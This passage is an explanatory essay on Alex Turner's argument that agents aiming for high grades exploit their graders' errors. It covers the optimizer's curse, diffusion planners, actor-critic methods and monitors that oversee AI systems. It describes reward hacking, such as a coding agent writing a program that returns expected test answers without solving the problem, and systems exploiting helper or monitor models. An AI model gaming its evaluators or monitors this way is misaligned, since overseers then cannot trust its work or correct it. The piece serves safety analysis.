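Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some agent designs invite exploitation whatever their goal. In these designs, an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* scores them, and the actor aims for a high grade. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor aims for the highest estimate rather than the most diamonds, and a plan that fools the grader into giving that estimate achieves its aim.

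The number of plans makes this worse. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans, and Turner expects some plans in any such space to fool whatever grader people can build. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence. Choosing a simpler goal, such as planting flowers, doesn't help, because the actor is still trying to get a high grade.

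He illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would judge to be hard work. At first both versions of the son behave alike. Then the second notices that his mother is attracted to his gym teacher, and that this makes her rate plans more highly if they involve time near the teacher. He therefore studies less and spends more time near the teacher.

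Turner connects this with the *optimizer's curse*, in which choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high. If all plans are equally good and the grader's errors are independent standard Gaussians, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of 10,000 by 3.85. Turner's preferred agent would value diamonds themselves, consider only a few plans, and avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it.

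Critics object that any useful planner has to compare plans, and that choosing the best one amounts to optimizing against an internal grader. Turner answers that an agent can use a grader without making high grades its goal. For example, someone who wants to have fun will reject a plan they know will seem fun but won't be, while someone whose goal is to find the most fun-seeming plan will accept it.

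This answer works only if the agent can tell that the evaluation is wrong. If its idea of fun is mistaken, it will approve the same bad plan after further reflection. One critic says the conflict has then only moved from actor and grader to designer and agent, because the agent may see what the designer calls an exploit as a clever solution.

Another critic points out that people plan in roughly the way Turner recommends and still fall for scams and talk themselves into joining cults. A system as capable as a whole society might have to consider as many ideas as that society does, and would then encounter as many bad ones. Turner partly accepted this, but maintained that looking for errors is much more dangerous than occasionally coming across one. The optimizer's-curse figures support him on that point. But they also show that when plans really do differ in quality, a cautious agent that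 considers only three will rarely find an exceptional one.

Turner's argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to do, and he explicitly excludes the use of rewards in training. Among the image methods, noise optimization fits his description best, because it searches for a high score every time it makes a picture. A generator fine-tuned with DRaFT doesn't search when it makes a picture, but it can still produce exploits because training has built them into its weights. Giving an agent an aim other than high grades therefore wouldn't remove errors it had picked up in training.

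### From pictures to plans

Several commenters discussed *diffusion planners*, the systems most similar to guided image generators. A diffusion planner starts from noise and denoises a whole sequence of actions or future states, while an evaluator's gradient steers it towards sequences with high predicted value. One of Grace's defenders noted that stronger guidance produces plans that score higher but are less realistic, the same trade-off as in images. The image results apply most directly to these planners because they have full gradient access.

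In other agents, the evaluator may be part of the same neural network as the planner, but that does not by itself give the agent a gradient. A running network performs only forward passes, so unless its designers add a backward pass, it can compare the scores of plans but can't compute how each detail of a plan affects the score. Training, however, can send gradients through the whole network. If training rewards plans that the internal evaluator scores highly, the planner can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors, even though the agent never computes a gradient itself.

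*Actor-critic* reinforcement learning carries this risk. The critic learns to predict reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. One commenter warned that when people stop supplying new labels, the critic stops improving and the actor can start to exploit it. Some actor-critic methods pass the critic's gradient to the actor, while others use only its scores.

Planners also have a source of error that pixel optimizers lack. They usually score a predicted outcome, r(f(a)), where a is the plan and f a model of its consequences. By the chain rule, the gradient is

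∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂f) · (∂f/∂a),

so an optimizer can raise the score through errors in the evaluator r or in the prediction f. A plan to collect diamonds might score well because f wrongly predicts that a mine is safe. For a plan with many steps, ∂f/∂a contains a long product of derivatives, like those in backpropagation through 50 denoising steps, and such gradients can explode or vanish. In long plans, exact gradients may therefore be less useful than they are for single images.

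Many evaluators of plans, such as human reviewers and software tests, return only a verdict. Turner expects adversarial inputs to cause little trouble when the agent has only a handful of actions to choose from, but serious trouble when an action can be several paragraphs of text, because there are far more possible actions.

A capable planner also doesn't have to search these candidates blindly. A coding agent that can read its tests may write a program that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. NIST, the US standards agency, warns of this kind of reward hacking in models trained by reinforcement learning. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but an agent that understands its evaluator can go straight to a very different plan. Withholding gradients therefore probably gives less protection against a planner that reasons than against an optimizer that adjusts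 pixels.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers when an AI system is likely to exploit a *helper*, meaning another model that assists in training or overseeing it. The risk is higher if the helper supplies the training signal or the system understands its own situation, and it also depends on the system's abilities and computing resources. The risk is lower if the system's goal is largely unrelated to the helper's output, as with a tool that inspects a network for hidden goals. On this account, gradient access makes the system better able to exploit a helper but gives it no reason to. A differentiable monitor whose verdicts never affect training or the choice of plans may face less pressure than a human reviewer whose approval is the system's reward.
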